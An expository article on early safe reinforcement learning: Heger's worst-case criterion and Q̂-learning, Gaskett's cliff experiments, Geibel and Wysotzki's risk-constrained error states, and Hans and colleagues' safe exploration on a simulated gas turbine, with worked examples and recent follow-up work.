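# Early safe reinforcement learning: worst cases, error states, safe exploration and the García–Fernández survey

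## Why average reward is not enough, and Heger's worst-case criterion of 1994

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do serious damage, such as crashing a helicopter. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected reward while also performing reasonably or respecting safety constraints, during learning, after it, or both. The early proposals differ mainly in how they define danger. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, judged an agent by the worst result it could produce. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) treated certain states as dangerous and limited the probability of entering them, and Hans and colleagues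 (2008) tried to protect the system while it was still learning.

### The standard model and its two problems

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

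One run under a policy produces a series of rewards, and their weighted sum is the return:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. Because transitions are partly a matter of chance, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. (García and Fernández use the word "return" for the expectation itself, which blurs a distinction that matters a good deal below.)

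An agent that knows all the transition probabilities can calculate the best policy. Usually it does not know them, and Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it sees a reward r and a next state s′, and corrects the estimate. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

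Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the agent's previous estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. Since η is small, one lucky or unlucky step changes the estimate only a little, and over many steps the estimate settles near an average. Law (2005) recounts in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers η on a suitable schedule.

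That condition requires the agent to explore, which means taking actions that look bad or whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. Suppose an agent walks along the edge of a cliff with four possible moves and ε = 0.1. Even if its estimates are perfect, it has a 2.5% chance on each step of randomly picking the move that goes over the edge, and the chance of a fall over ten steps is about 22%.

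A finished policy can have the highest value and still occasionally produce a disastrous run, because many good runs make up for a bad one in the average. More training does not help, since the fault is in the goal. Trial and error can also cause a disaster during training, long before the policy is finished. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Law similarly notes that learning takes place over many "reincarnations" of the agent, which are rarely possible in real life.

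### Heger's criterion

Heger dealt with the goal. Decision theorists had long known that the expected value can be a treacherous guide, Heger argued, and had proposed many alternatives, which most researchers in reinforcement learning had ignored. The alternative that Heger took up was the minimax criterion, or worst-case criterion: rank each policy by the lowest return it can produce, however unlikely, and choose the policy whose lowest return is highest. In symbols,

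max over π of [ min over w in Ω(π) of R(w) ]

where Ω(π) is the set of all trajectories, that is, all sequences of states and actions, that can occur under policy π. García and Fernández put an expectation inside the minimum, but if the transitions fix the rewards, the return along one trajectory is a single number and there is nothing left to average.

The García–Fernández survey reproduces Heger's example, a small MDP with three states and two policies. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but its worst run yields only 44 + 2γ. Policy μ always yields 310 + 2γ. Choosing π therefore raises the expected return by 1 but lowers the worst-case return by 266. That is hard to justify unless the agent will repeat the task very often and can tolerate the bad runs.

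Heger's criterion looks good with these numbers, but a small change makes it look bad. Suppose μ's return were 45 + 2γ instead. The criterion would still rank μ above π because μ's worst-case return would be 1 higher, even though its average return would be 266 lower. The ranking would be the same whether the bad run under π happened once in ten tries or once in a billion.

### How Q̂-learning works

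To learn such policies without a model, Heger designed a counterpart to Q-learning called Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat"). In terms of rewards, the update is

Q̂(s,a) ← min( Q̂(s,a), r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′) )

When the rule is written for rewards, the agent compares its old estimate with a new one from the latest step and keeps the lower. Heger wrote the rule for costs, which the agent wants to keep low, so the original swaps the minimum and the maximum.

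In Heger's example, suppose that the first action under each policy starts with an estimate of 1,000, that the agent already knows about the reward of 2 that comes afterwards, and that π has only one outcome besides the bad one. That outcome must give a reward above 311, because the average is 311. When the agent tries μ's action once, the estimate for that action drops to 310 + 2γ and stays there. When it tries π's action and gets the good outcome, the estimate for π's action ends up somewhat higher than that. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate then keeps choosing π's action until it receives 44. The estimate for π's action falls to 44 + 2γ, later good outcomes cannot raise it, and the agent switches to μ for good.

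So estimates can only fall, which means they must start at or above the true worst-case value. If no reward exceeds r_max and γ is below 1, then r_max/(1 − γ) is a safe starting point. The update needs no learning rate, because small steps serve to average out chance and the update takes a minimum instead of an average. One bad observation is enough to lower the estimate. For the same reason, probabilities don't affect the final estimate. A transition with a chance of one in a million lowers it as far as a transition with a chance of one in two. An outcome's probability p affects only how long it takes to appear, which is 1/p tries on average.

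Q̂-learning gives no protection during learning, because the agent learns to avoid the worst outcome only by experiencing it. If that outcome destroys the robot, it cannot use what it has learned. The rule is also sensitive to faulty data, because a single false sensor reading that looks like a disaster stays in the estimates permanently.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, the estimates converge if they start high and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If every estimate is at or above its true worst-case value, every update also produces a number at or above that value, so the estimates never fall too far. Repeated trials eventually produce every possible outcome, and the bad ones pull the estimates down to their worst-case values. García and Fernández describe Q̂ as essentially a lower bound on value, which is right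 once the estimates have converged. During learning, the estimates approach the worst case from above, so a half-trained agent is too optimistic about the dangers it has not yet met.

All this assumes a table with one entry for each state and action, which is not feasible for large problems. García and Fernández credit Jiang and colleagues (1998) with a convergence theory for Q̂-learning with state aggregation, which treats groups of states as one. Convergence is not guaranteed in general with neural networks and other approximators. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) analyses how much performance an agent loses, under either the expected-return or the worst-case criterion, when it acts on an approximate value function.

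### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a cliff world, a grid where the agent has to walk past a drop to reach a goal and chance affects its moves. According to Law's fuller account, when the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square.

This behaviour follows from Heger's criterion. If every route to the goal carries some chance of a fall, then the worst case of every route includes the fall, and the agent can only control the penalties it incurs before falling. Let each step carry a penalty c and a fall a penalty F. Jumping at once gives a total penalty of F, while taking one step and then falling gives c + γF. Jumping gives the lower total whenever F is less than c/(1 − γ), which is the total penalty for walking forever. Without discounting, jumping at once gives the lower total for any positive c.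 The criterion ignores the probability of arriving safely, even if it is 99%.

Gaskett also ran the agent with ε-greedy exploration, and this time it found a path very close to the edge. A method that people would adopt for caution had therefore produced a suicidal agent in one condition and a reckless one in the other. Law does not explain the difference, but the criterion gives the agent no reason to keep away from an edge if a fall is possible on every path. A wide detour makes a fall less likely, but it does not change the worst case.

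Gaskett concluded, in Law's summary, that such pessimism suits adversarial games and little else. An opponent in a game deliberately looks for the most damaging move, whereas wind and wheel slip are not deliberate. Mihatsch and Neuneier had similarly objected in 2002 that the criterion is too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. A designer can answer that some losses are unacceptable at any probability, and that if a policy exists that rules them out entirely, Heger's criterion will select it. No such policy exists in cliff worlds with unavoidable risk, and a physical machine is seldom entirely free of risk.

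### Two softer versions

Heger had already proposed a way to leave out the rarest events. The α-value of a policy is a return that the policy falls below with probability less than α, and the agent ignores returns below that value. With α at 1%, the agent judges a policy by about its return in the worst run out of a hundred. If the bad run under π in Heger's example has a probability under 1%, the agent ignores it and again prefers π.

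This keeps one-in-a-billion events from dominating the evaluation, but it also treats a loss of a hundred and a loss of a million as the same when both fall below the cut-off. The measure is also harder to learn. It is a quantile of the return, called value at risk in finance, and Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for value at risk may depend on the history of the run as well as the current state. When it does, the simple step-by-step update of Q̂-learning is not enough.

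Gaskett's own remedy, β-pessimistic Q-learning, keeps the simple update. It follows an older rule from decision theory, the Hurwicz criterion, which mixes the best case and the worst case by a fixed weight. Here the weight is β, between 0 and 1:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ( (1 − β) max Q(s′,a′) + β min Q(s′,a′) ) − Q(s,a) ]

Mahajan and Seymour give the rule in this form. The survey by García and Fernández omits the final "− Q(s,a)", without which the method could not work. If the target value were 10 at every step, the survey's version would add 10η to the estimate each time, without limit, whereas the correct rule would settle at 10.

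At β = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández write that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm, but this is not Heger's minimax. Gaskett's rule takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, while Heger's takes it over the possible random outcomes. An agent with β = 1 therefore expects average behaviour from the environment and the worst possible choices from itself. For example, suppose an agent is moving near a cliff and every move goes exactly as intended. Heger's criterion gives the same policy as ordinary Q-learning, because no outcome is random. Gaskett's rule still lowers the value of every square beside the edge, because one of the actions available there leads over it. Mahajan and Seymour describe how psychologists have used the rule as a model of anxiety, in which a high β represents the belief that one's own future attempts to avoid harm will fail.

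Even a small amount of this pessimism has a large effect. Suppose the next square offers a step forward worth 10 and a step over the edge worth −100. The square is worth −1 at β = 0.1 and −45 at β = 0.5. Gaskett's results fit this pattern. García and Fernández report that at β = 0.5 the agent was as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning, although it sometimes reached the goal.

### Between the average and the worst case

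Recent work returns to chance outcomes and adjusts how heavily the bad ones count. Su and colleagues use the entropic risk measure, which replaces the expected return with

−(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λR) ]

As λ approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and as λ grows without limit it becomes the worst case. Heger's example shows the range, if one assumes a probability for the bad run. Say that it is 1 in 100 and that π has one other outcome, which must then pay about 313.7 to keep the average at 311. Leaving out the 2γ common to both policies, the scores are:

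| λ | Score of π | Score of μ | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 311 | 310 | π |
| 0.001 | 310.6 | 310 | π |
| 0.01 | 300.7 | 310 | μ |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 310 | μ |
| unlimited (worst case) | 44 | 310 | μ |

Probability still matters at every setting except the last, unlike in Heger's criterion. If the bad run happened once in a million tries, π would again score higher at λ = 0.01.

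The learning rule of Su and colleagues does not require the transition probabilities. It computes the gap z between new and old estimates as Q-learning does, but without discounting, and then changes the estimate by η(1 − exp(−λz)). The estimate therefore rises by 0.86η when λz = 2 and falls by 6.4η when λz = −2. Estimates can recover slowly from a bad observation, whereas in Q̂-learning they never do. Su and colleagues prove convergence if the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and z stays within set bounds. The bounds are necessary because, without discounting, the score can fall to minus infinity when λ is large. For this reason, Su and colleagues add a second algorithm for a related measure, the entropic value at risk, which is always finite. Its parameter α ranges from 1 (the average) to 0 (the worst case),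 and the algorithm tries a range of λ values to find the one that matches α.

Su and colleagues tested this second algorithm on their own cliff task, where each move goes as intended with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.03. At α = 0.2 the agent moved away from the edge and still headed for the goal, which Gaskett could not get Q̂-learning to do. Its return averaged 1.92 over 48,000 simulated runs, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 2. At α = 0.6 the average return was −0.074, although an agent that gives less weight to bad runs should average at least about as much. The score at any α cannot exceed the average return, so the more cautious policy looks better even when scored at α = 0.6, and the α = 0.6 run had probably not found its best policy. The evidence for convergence at α = 0.2 is firmer, because after about 20,000 samples the learned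 score matched the one they calculated from the full model.

*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) moves more directly from the average to the worst case. For each transition, the method draws N possible next states, takes the worst of them, and mixes the result with the ordinary average using a chosen weight. As N grows, the worst of the sample approaches the worst case. The experiments use N = 2, which gives what economists have long called the mean–Gini model. With the same assumed probability of 1 in 100, the worst of two draws under π averages 308.3, so μ scores higher than π once the pessimistic part has more than about 37% of the weight. However, an agent acting in the world sees only one next state per action, so the other draw has to come from another source, such as a simulator.

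*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) indicates how much data such caution may require by bounding regret, the total shortfall against the best policy during learning. Over K runs of H steps each, with d features describing the states and actions, the regret is at most of the order of d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor N^(H−1) reflects how the pessimism of each step compounds over the whole run. For runs of ten steps, it is 512 at N = 2 and a billion at N = 10. The bound may overstate the actual regret, but it climbs steeply as N grows and the measure approaches Heger's criterion.

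## Geibel and Wysotzki's error states: limiting the probability of disaster

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk by the states a process can enter, whereas Heger's criterion and its softer versions define it by the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes some limit. The return measures the plant's yield, and variation in yield between runs has little to do with whether the plant explodes. Geibel (2001) had already proposed this view in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, where the dangerous states are called "fatal states".

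Geibel and Wysotzki wanted the user to state an acceptable probability of an explosion directly, instead of giving explosions a large negative reward, the obvious method for an ordinary agent. With a penalty, the return has to express an explosion in the same units as yield, which seemed wrong to them where human lives are affected. They also pointed out that a designer who picks a penalty does not know what probability of explosion will result. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent might cause an explosion once in a hundred runs or once in a million, depending on how much extra yield the risky actions bring.

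The second objection is stronger. Accepting a 1% chance of an explosion for the sake of yield also weighs lives against output, even if nobody writes down what a life is worth. But an engineer can at least check a probability against test runs.

### Risk as an expected cost

The designer marks a set of states Φ as error states, and a run ends as soon as it enters one. Runs may also end harmlessly, for example at a goal. The risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability of ending in an error state:

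ρ(s) = P( the run enters Φ | it starts in s and follows π )

To learn this by trial and error, the agent needs to express it as a sum of signals received along the way, as it does with value. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore added a second signal, a cost r̄ that is 1 when the agent reaches an error state and 0 at every other step. Since the run ends there, the agent can pay this cost at most once. The total over a run is 1 if the run ends in an error and 0 if it does not, so the expected total is

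1 · ρ + 0 · (1 − ρ) = ρ

If 3 runs in 100 end in an explosion, the average cost is 0.03, the same as the frequency of explosions. The two are equal only without discounting, which would make a later error count as less than 1 and understate the risk.

The task is then to maximise value subject to

ρ(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s that matters

where the user sets the risk threshold ω. This is a constrained MDP, an MDP in which the agent maximises value subject to a limit on a second quantity. The agent does not try to make the risk as small as possible. Below ω it may take any risk that pays.

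### The algorithm

The agent keeps two tables, Q for value and Q̄ for risk, and chooses the action with the highest weighted score ξQ(s,a) − Q̄(s,a). If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher Q. After each step it updates both tables:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a) ]

Q̄(s,a) ← Q̄(s,a) + η [ r̄ + Q̄(s′,a\*) − Q̄(s,a) ]

Here a\* is the action with the highest weighted score in the next state. Both updates must use the same a\*. If each table were updated using its own best action, Q would give the value of a policy that only maximizes reward and Q̄ the risk of a policy that only minimizes risk, so no single policy would have both that value and that risk.

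The weight ξ starts at 0, where only risk counts and the agent learns a minimum-risk policy. If that policy's risk is above ω, the agent has found no policy that meets the limit, and the user has to relax the limit or change the system. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, and the agent relearns at each step, starting from the previous tables. As ξ rises, value counts for more and risk tends to increase. The search stops when the risk of some relevant state exceeds ω, and the agent keeps a policy from before that point.

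For a fixed ξ and finitely many states, learning is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the weighted score if value and risk have the same discount factor. If that factor is 1, the guarantee also requires a further condition, such as every policy eventually ending the run. With a discounted value and an undiscounted risk, the agent may switch back and forth between policies. To prevent this, Geibel and Wysotzki suggested discounting the risk during learning while keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to compare with ω. As with Q̂-learning, the guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

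Even when every stage converges, the search can miss the best permitted policy. Suppose that three policies have risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and values of 0, 4 and 10, and that ω is 0.1. The second policy is the best one within the limit. But the first has the highest weighted score up to ξ = 0.02 and the third does above that, so the search never selects the second and returns the first, which has a value of 0. An agent that chose between the first and third policies by tossing a coin at the start of each run would do better than the second policy, with an average value of 5 at the same risk of 0.1. The best solution to a constrained MDP often involves this kind of randomness. Geibel and Wysotzki excluded such policies because they wanted an efficient method and a predictable agent.

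Geibel's 2006 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, tested how much this hurts performance in practice. On randomly generated MDPs with up to 50 states, the weighted method did about as well as linear programming, which was given the full model and can find policies that make random choices. The policies linear programming found rarely used randomness. Geibel noted that one can construct problems by hand where linear programming would do better.

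### What the search adds to a penalty

When the two discount factors are equal, the weighted score is the value of an ordinary MDP with reward ξr − r̄. Dividing this reward by ξ gives r − r̄/ξ and does not change which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if it received the original reward plus a penalty of −1/ξ for entering an error state. At ξ = 0.64, the penalty is about −1.56.

The method does therefore penalise the explosion, but the user sets only the risk limit ω, and the search finds the penalty that meets it. With a hand-chosen penalty, the user has to find out the risk afterwards. The separate table Q̄ makes the search possible because it shows the risk of each policy along the way. An agent with a single table of penalised values cannot distinguish a small chance of disaster from a slightly lower yield.

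### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the method on a grid of 6 × 6 squares. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the lower left, next to the error states, and the other is in the upper right corner, far from them. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, and every other reward is 0. A move goes astray with probability 0.21. The discount factor for value is 0.9, so the agent prefers the nearer goal, and ω is 0.13.

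The minimum-risk policy keeps the risk below the threshold on every square outside the error states and has a mean value of 0.442. From some squares it heads for the more distant goal. The maximum-value policy has a mean value of 0.46, but its risk exceeds the threshold on two squares. Both lie three steps from the lower goal along a dangerous edge, and the policy sends the agent straight along it. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that turns away from the edge on those two squares but still takes the short route from squares closer to the goal. The version with discounted risk, to which the penalty of −1.56 strictly applies, produced the same policy.

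These results depend on what "astray" means. Geibel and Wysotzki wrote that the agent then moves in one of the three other directions, which would give each a probability of 0.07 if they are equally likely. But then the risk two steps from the lower goal would be about 0.15, which exceeds the final policy's limit. If 0.21 is instead the chance of a random move in any of the four directions, including the intended one, that risk is about 0.11 and the number of unsafe squares matches the published count.

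Heger's criterion cannot rank the policies in this grid. As in Gaskett's cliff world, no policy rules out disaster, so every policy has the same worst-case return, here 0. Variance is not a reliable measure of the danger either. A policy that heads straight for the nearest error state earns 0 almost every time, so its return varies little. Geibel and Wysotzki found that its variance was no higher than that of a policy heading for the goals.

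### The feed tank

The main experiment used a simulated control task from Li and colleagues (2002). A tank collects liquid from other plants and feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances and works best with a steady flow of 0.8. The controller sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps and loses reward equal to the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and it is an error if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

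The two aims conflict because the inflow is random and heavy at the start. With average inflows and a constant outflow of 0.8, the level rises to 0.74 after four steps, and the stated random variation pushes it over the limit at that step in about 30% of runs. To reduce the risk, the controller has to let out more than 0.8 early on.

Geibel and Wysotzki trained a closed-loop controller, which receives the time and the current tank level, and an open-loop controller, which receives only the time and its own past actions. The open-loop controller therefore produces a fixed schedule of 16 outflows, as does the method of Li and colleagues. Geibel and Wysotzki trained each controller ten times and tested each learned policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal flow, where lower is better.

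| Method | At most 20% risk | At most 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Closed-loop learning | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Open-loop learning | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop controller did best in both columns, but unlike the schedule of Li and colleagues, it could react to the tank level. The open-loop controller is the fairer comparison, and its deviation was 15% lower than theirs at the looser limit and 29% higher at the stricter one. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from feedback and not from the learning algorithm. Learning can be used more widely, though, since Li and colleagues relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Neither assumption held in a harder version with limits on the concentrations of the two substances, where the lowest risk that the learning agent reached was 6.2%. A user who wanted a risk of at most 5% would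 have found at ξ = 0 that this controller could not achieve it.

Geibel and Wysotzki also ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's method on the tank. This method adjusts the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which is positive when a step turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. It multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. At κ = 0.5, a negative error counts three times as much as a positive one of the same size, and as κ approaches 1 the agent approaches the worst-case criterion.

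On the tank task, the agent learned the same policy at every setting of κ, ignoring the tank level and always choosing an outflow of 0.8. The reward depends only on the chosen outflow, so this policy receives exactly 0 at every step, the best possible reward, whether or not the tank overflows. Because the reward never varies under this policy, there are no worse-than-expected outcomes for κ to magnify. The comparison is a little unfair to Mihatsch and Neuneier, because their method uses only the reward, which here doesn't reflect the danger. With a penalty for overflowing, κ could have made a difference, but the user would again have had to choose the penalty.

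### Learning the risk requires accidents

As with Q̂-learning, the most serious objection is that the agent learns about a danger only by running into it. Setting ξ to 0 at first does not help if Q̄ is still 0 everywhere, because all actions then tie and the agent picks the one with the highest value. The agent also needs repeated visits, not just one accident, to estimate a probability, and it gets fewer examples of errors as it becomes better at avoiding them.

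García and Fernández measured this delay in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014, first appeared in 2012), where they compared the method with their own algorithm. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the agent learned the risk only after about 6,000 of 12,000 episodes. In simulated helicopter hovering, it took about 3,000 of 5,000 episodes, and crashes fell considerably only after that. In a business simulator, the agent went bankrupt too rarely in 100 episodes to learn the risk at all. García and Fernández had adapted the method to continuous actions and used fixed values of ξ, so the exact figures may not apply to the original. The original also needs accidents to learn the risk, because both versions learn it through the same update rule.

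The accidents can happen in a simulator. Geibel and Wysotzki intended their algorithm for a "simulated or real process", and their tank experiments were simulated. *SafeMimic* (2025), a system for robots that imitate human demonstrations, also uses simulation to learn the probability of each kind of failure, such as a collision or excessive force, because learning this on a real robot would be dangerous. It then takes the highest of these separate estimates as the overall risk. This can be too low, because if two independent failures each have a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 19%.

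A simulator also helps only as far as it is accurate and the agent has explored it. In their later survey, García and Fernández warned that policies learned in simulation often transfer badly, because heavy optimisation exploits the simulator's simplifications. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the agent learns a safety policy before it explores, and most of the remaining failures occurred in regions where this training had been insufficient.

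### Constraints on probability in 2025 and 2026

Constrained MDPs are now a standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, but most methods limit the expected total cost. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) point out that such a limit may not control rare disasters. For instance, a policy that costs 1 in every run has the same expected cost as one that costs 100 in 1% of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation avoids this problem because no run can cost more than 1.

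Some recent work uses nearly the same formulation as Geibel and Wysotzki. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises expected reward while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps below a bound δ. Lu and Yi treat a more general case, in which the agent must keep its accumulated costs within a budget with high probability. They add the remaining budget to the state, so that the probability of exceeding the budget follows a step-by-step rule like the one for Q̄. With a budget of zero and costs only in error states, this probability is ρ. Since the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it computes the highest risk consistent with its data. The number of samples needed to certify safety grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. The method also assumes that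 the agent can sample the result of any action in any state, which in practice requires a simulator.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory covers a direct limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, but this limit tended to stall learning in the experiments, possibly because a signal that arrives only once per run is too sparse to learn from. They used a cost for every unsafe step instead. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below δ, since a run that leaves the safe set has at least one such step. However, limiting the expected number of steps is stricter than limiting the probability directly. If a typical violation lasts 50 steps, a limit of δ = 0.1 allows a violation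 in only one run out of 500, rather than one in 10.

Mestres and colleagues' algorithm has no penalty weight. At each update, it looks for the policy change closest to what the reward alone would favour, among those that keep the estimated cost under control. In a squatting task, it was safer than two established constrained methods and performed at least as well. Ordinary training with a fixed penalty did about as well when the weight was right, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. The search for ξ addressed this difficulty in 2005. The theory behind the algorithm also bounds violations during training, although the experiments did not meet all of its assumptions.

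Other methods aim to make the risk estimate trustworthy. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, so a loose bound makes the policy look more dangerous than it is. Geibel and Wysotzki's discounted risk instead underestimates the danger. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) separates learning a policy from verifying that its whole trajectory stays safe with high probability. Geibel and Wysotzki could only estimate the risk from test runs after learning, and even 1,000 runs without an error cannot rule out a risk of about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

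## Safe exploration in Hans and colleagues, 2008: avoiding damage while learning

Heger's agent and Geibel and Wysotzki's agent both have to experience a disaster before they can learn to avoid it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn without experiencing one. They worked at Siemens and had real industrial plants in mind, such as gas turbines.

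Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, describes the task of running a turbine so that it delivers the required power with low emissions and little vibration from combustion. Operators choose the settings from tables and experience, and conventional controllers hold the turbine at those settings. A learning agent could take more conditions into account than the tables do and adapt as the turbine wears. To learn, however, it has to try new settings on a machine in production, where strong vibrations cause damage.

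### Fatal transitions and the states that lead to them

Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding fatal transitions from there. A state is critical if such a policy exists but at least one available action could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

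For example, a car heading for a wall is in a critical state while it can still stop in time. Once its braking distance exceeds the distance to the wall, the state is supercritical, although the car is still undamaged.

The method requires that a safe policy exist and that exploration start in a safe state. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states and leads from any critical state back to a safe one in finitely many non-fatal steps. These definitions count every outcome with a probability above zero, as Heger's criterion does. On a cliff path where every move carries some chance of a fall, all states are therefore supercritical and the method cannot start.

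### Safety function, backup policy and levels

Before trying an action, the agent uses a safety function to judge whether it could still recover afterwards. The function estimates the lowest single reward the agent would receive if it took the action and then followed a backup policy, which is meant to lead the system back to a known, safe area. If this estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action. The safety function is hard to specify in advance, so the agent learns it during exploration. It records the lowest reward that follows each action it tries and extrapolates to actions it has not tried.

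Many plants already have a controller that is safe but not optimal, and this can serve as the backup policy. Otherwise the agent has to learn one from recorded data. Ordinary Q-learning is unsuitable because the policy with the highest return may include a fatal transition. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, which normally sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

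Q_min(s,a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s,a,s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′,a′) ]

Here R(s,a,s′) is the reward for the step from s to s′, and the outer minimum covers every next state that can occur. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q_min and so maximises the lowest reward still to come, which means that later gains cannot make up for a fatal step. Suppose one route gives rewards of 5, 5 and −2 and another gives 1, 1 and 1. Heger's Q̂-learning adds up rewards, so without discounting it scores the routes at 8 and 3, and the agent takes the first. The altered equation scores them at −2 and 1, so the agent takes the second.

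The equation also has trivial solutions. If no reward is below −10, setting every Q_min to −10 satisfies it, because the minimum of any reward and −10 is −10. Setting every value to −1,000 also works. These solutions rate all actions equally, so they are useless for control. In a finite MDP, one can find the useful solution by starting every estimate at or above the highest possible reward and applying the equation repeatedly. The estimates then fall only as far as the rewards require.

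The agent also explores gradually, level by level. The starting state has level 0. When the agent discovers a new state by trying an action, that state is assigned a level one above that of the state the agent came from. New states that the agent passes through under the backup policy are assigned the current level. The agent tries all apparently safe actions at one level before moving on to the next.

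The agent therefore often has to return to a state with untried actions. In a small deterministic problem, it can find a route by searching a graph of the transitions it has seen. For other problems, Hans and colleagues grouped similar states, gave a reward of 1 for reaching a target group, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to find the way.

### The BurnSim turbine

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the strength h of a humming in the combustion chamber. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. With f′ and h′ for the values after the step, the rules are

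h′ = max( 2f′h, f′/5 )

r = 4f′² − ( (h′ − f′/5) / 5 )²

More fuel increases the reward, and humming reduces it. The humming grows at every step when the fuel level is above 0.5 and dies down when it is below 0.5. The threshold τ is −1.

Suppose the agent reaches fuel 0.9 and humming 5. The reward is about 2.31, which looks excellent. The table shows what happens if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can.

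| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.90 | 5 | 3.24 − 0.93 = 2.31 |
| First cut | 0.85 | 2 × 0.85 × 5 = 8.5 | 2.89 − 2.78 = 0.11 |
| Second cut | 0.80 | 2 × 0.80 × 8.5 = 13.6 | 2.56 − 7.23 = −4.67 |

Keeping or raising the fuel makes the humming worse, so every choice of actions leads to a fatal transition within two steps, which means the state was already supercritical when it was reached.

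A state can look safe even when a fatal transition is already unavoidable. At fuel 0.9, the reward stays above −1 until the humming reaches about 10.5. But the agent needs eight cuts to bring the fuel down to 0.5, and the humming grows 9.8-fold on the way, so the agent can avoid a fatal transition only if the humming starts no higher than about 0.73. The safety function detects the problem because it covers the whole descent. From a humming of 5, the lowest reward during the descent is about −95.

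The example also shows a weakness in defining danger through reward. García and Fernández objected that Hans and colleagues had again tied risk to reward, which Geibel and Wysotzki had avoided. In BurnSim, humming counts as fatal above about 5.0 when fuel is 0.05, but only above about 10.9 when fuel is 0.95, because the reward for power offsets the penalty. If damage depends on the humming alone, the threshold allows about twice as much of it when the turbine is producing more power.

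### Two experiments without a fatal transition

In the first experiment, the backup policy was a given controller that raised the fuel when it was at 0.4 or below and cut it otherwise. The agent navigated by graph search. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded while a teacher controlled the simulation, and used the method with grouped states. Neither agent caused a fatal transition, and both explored large parts of the state space.

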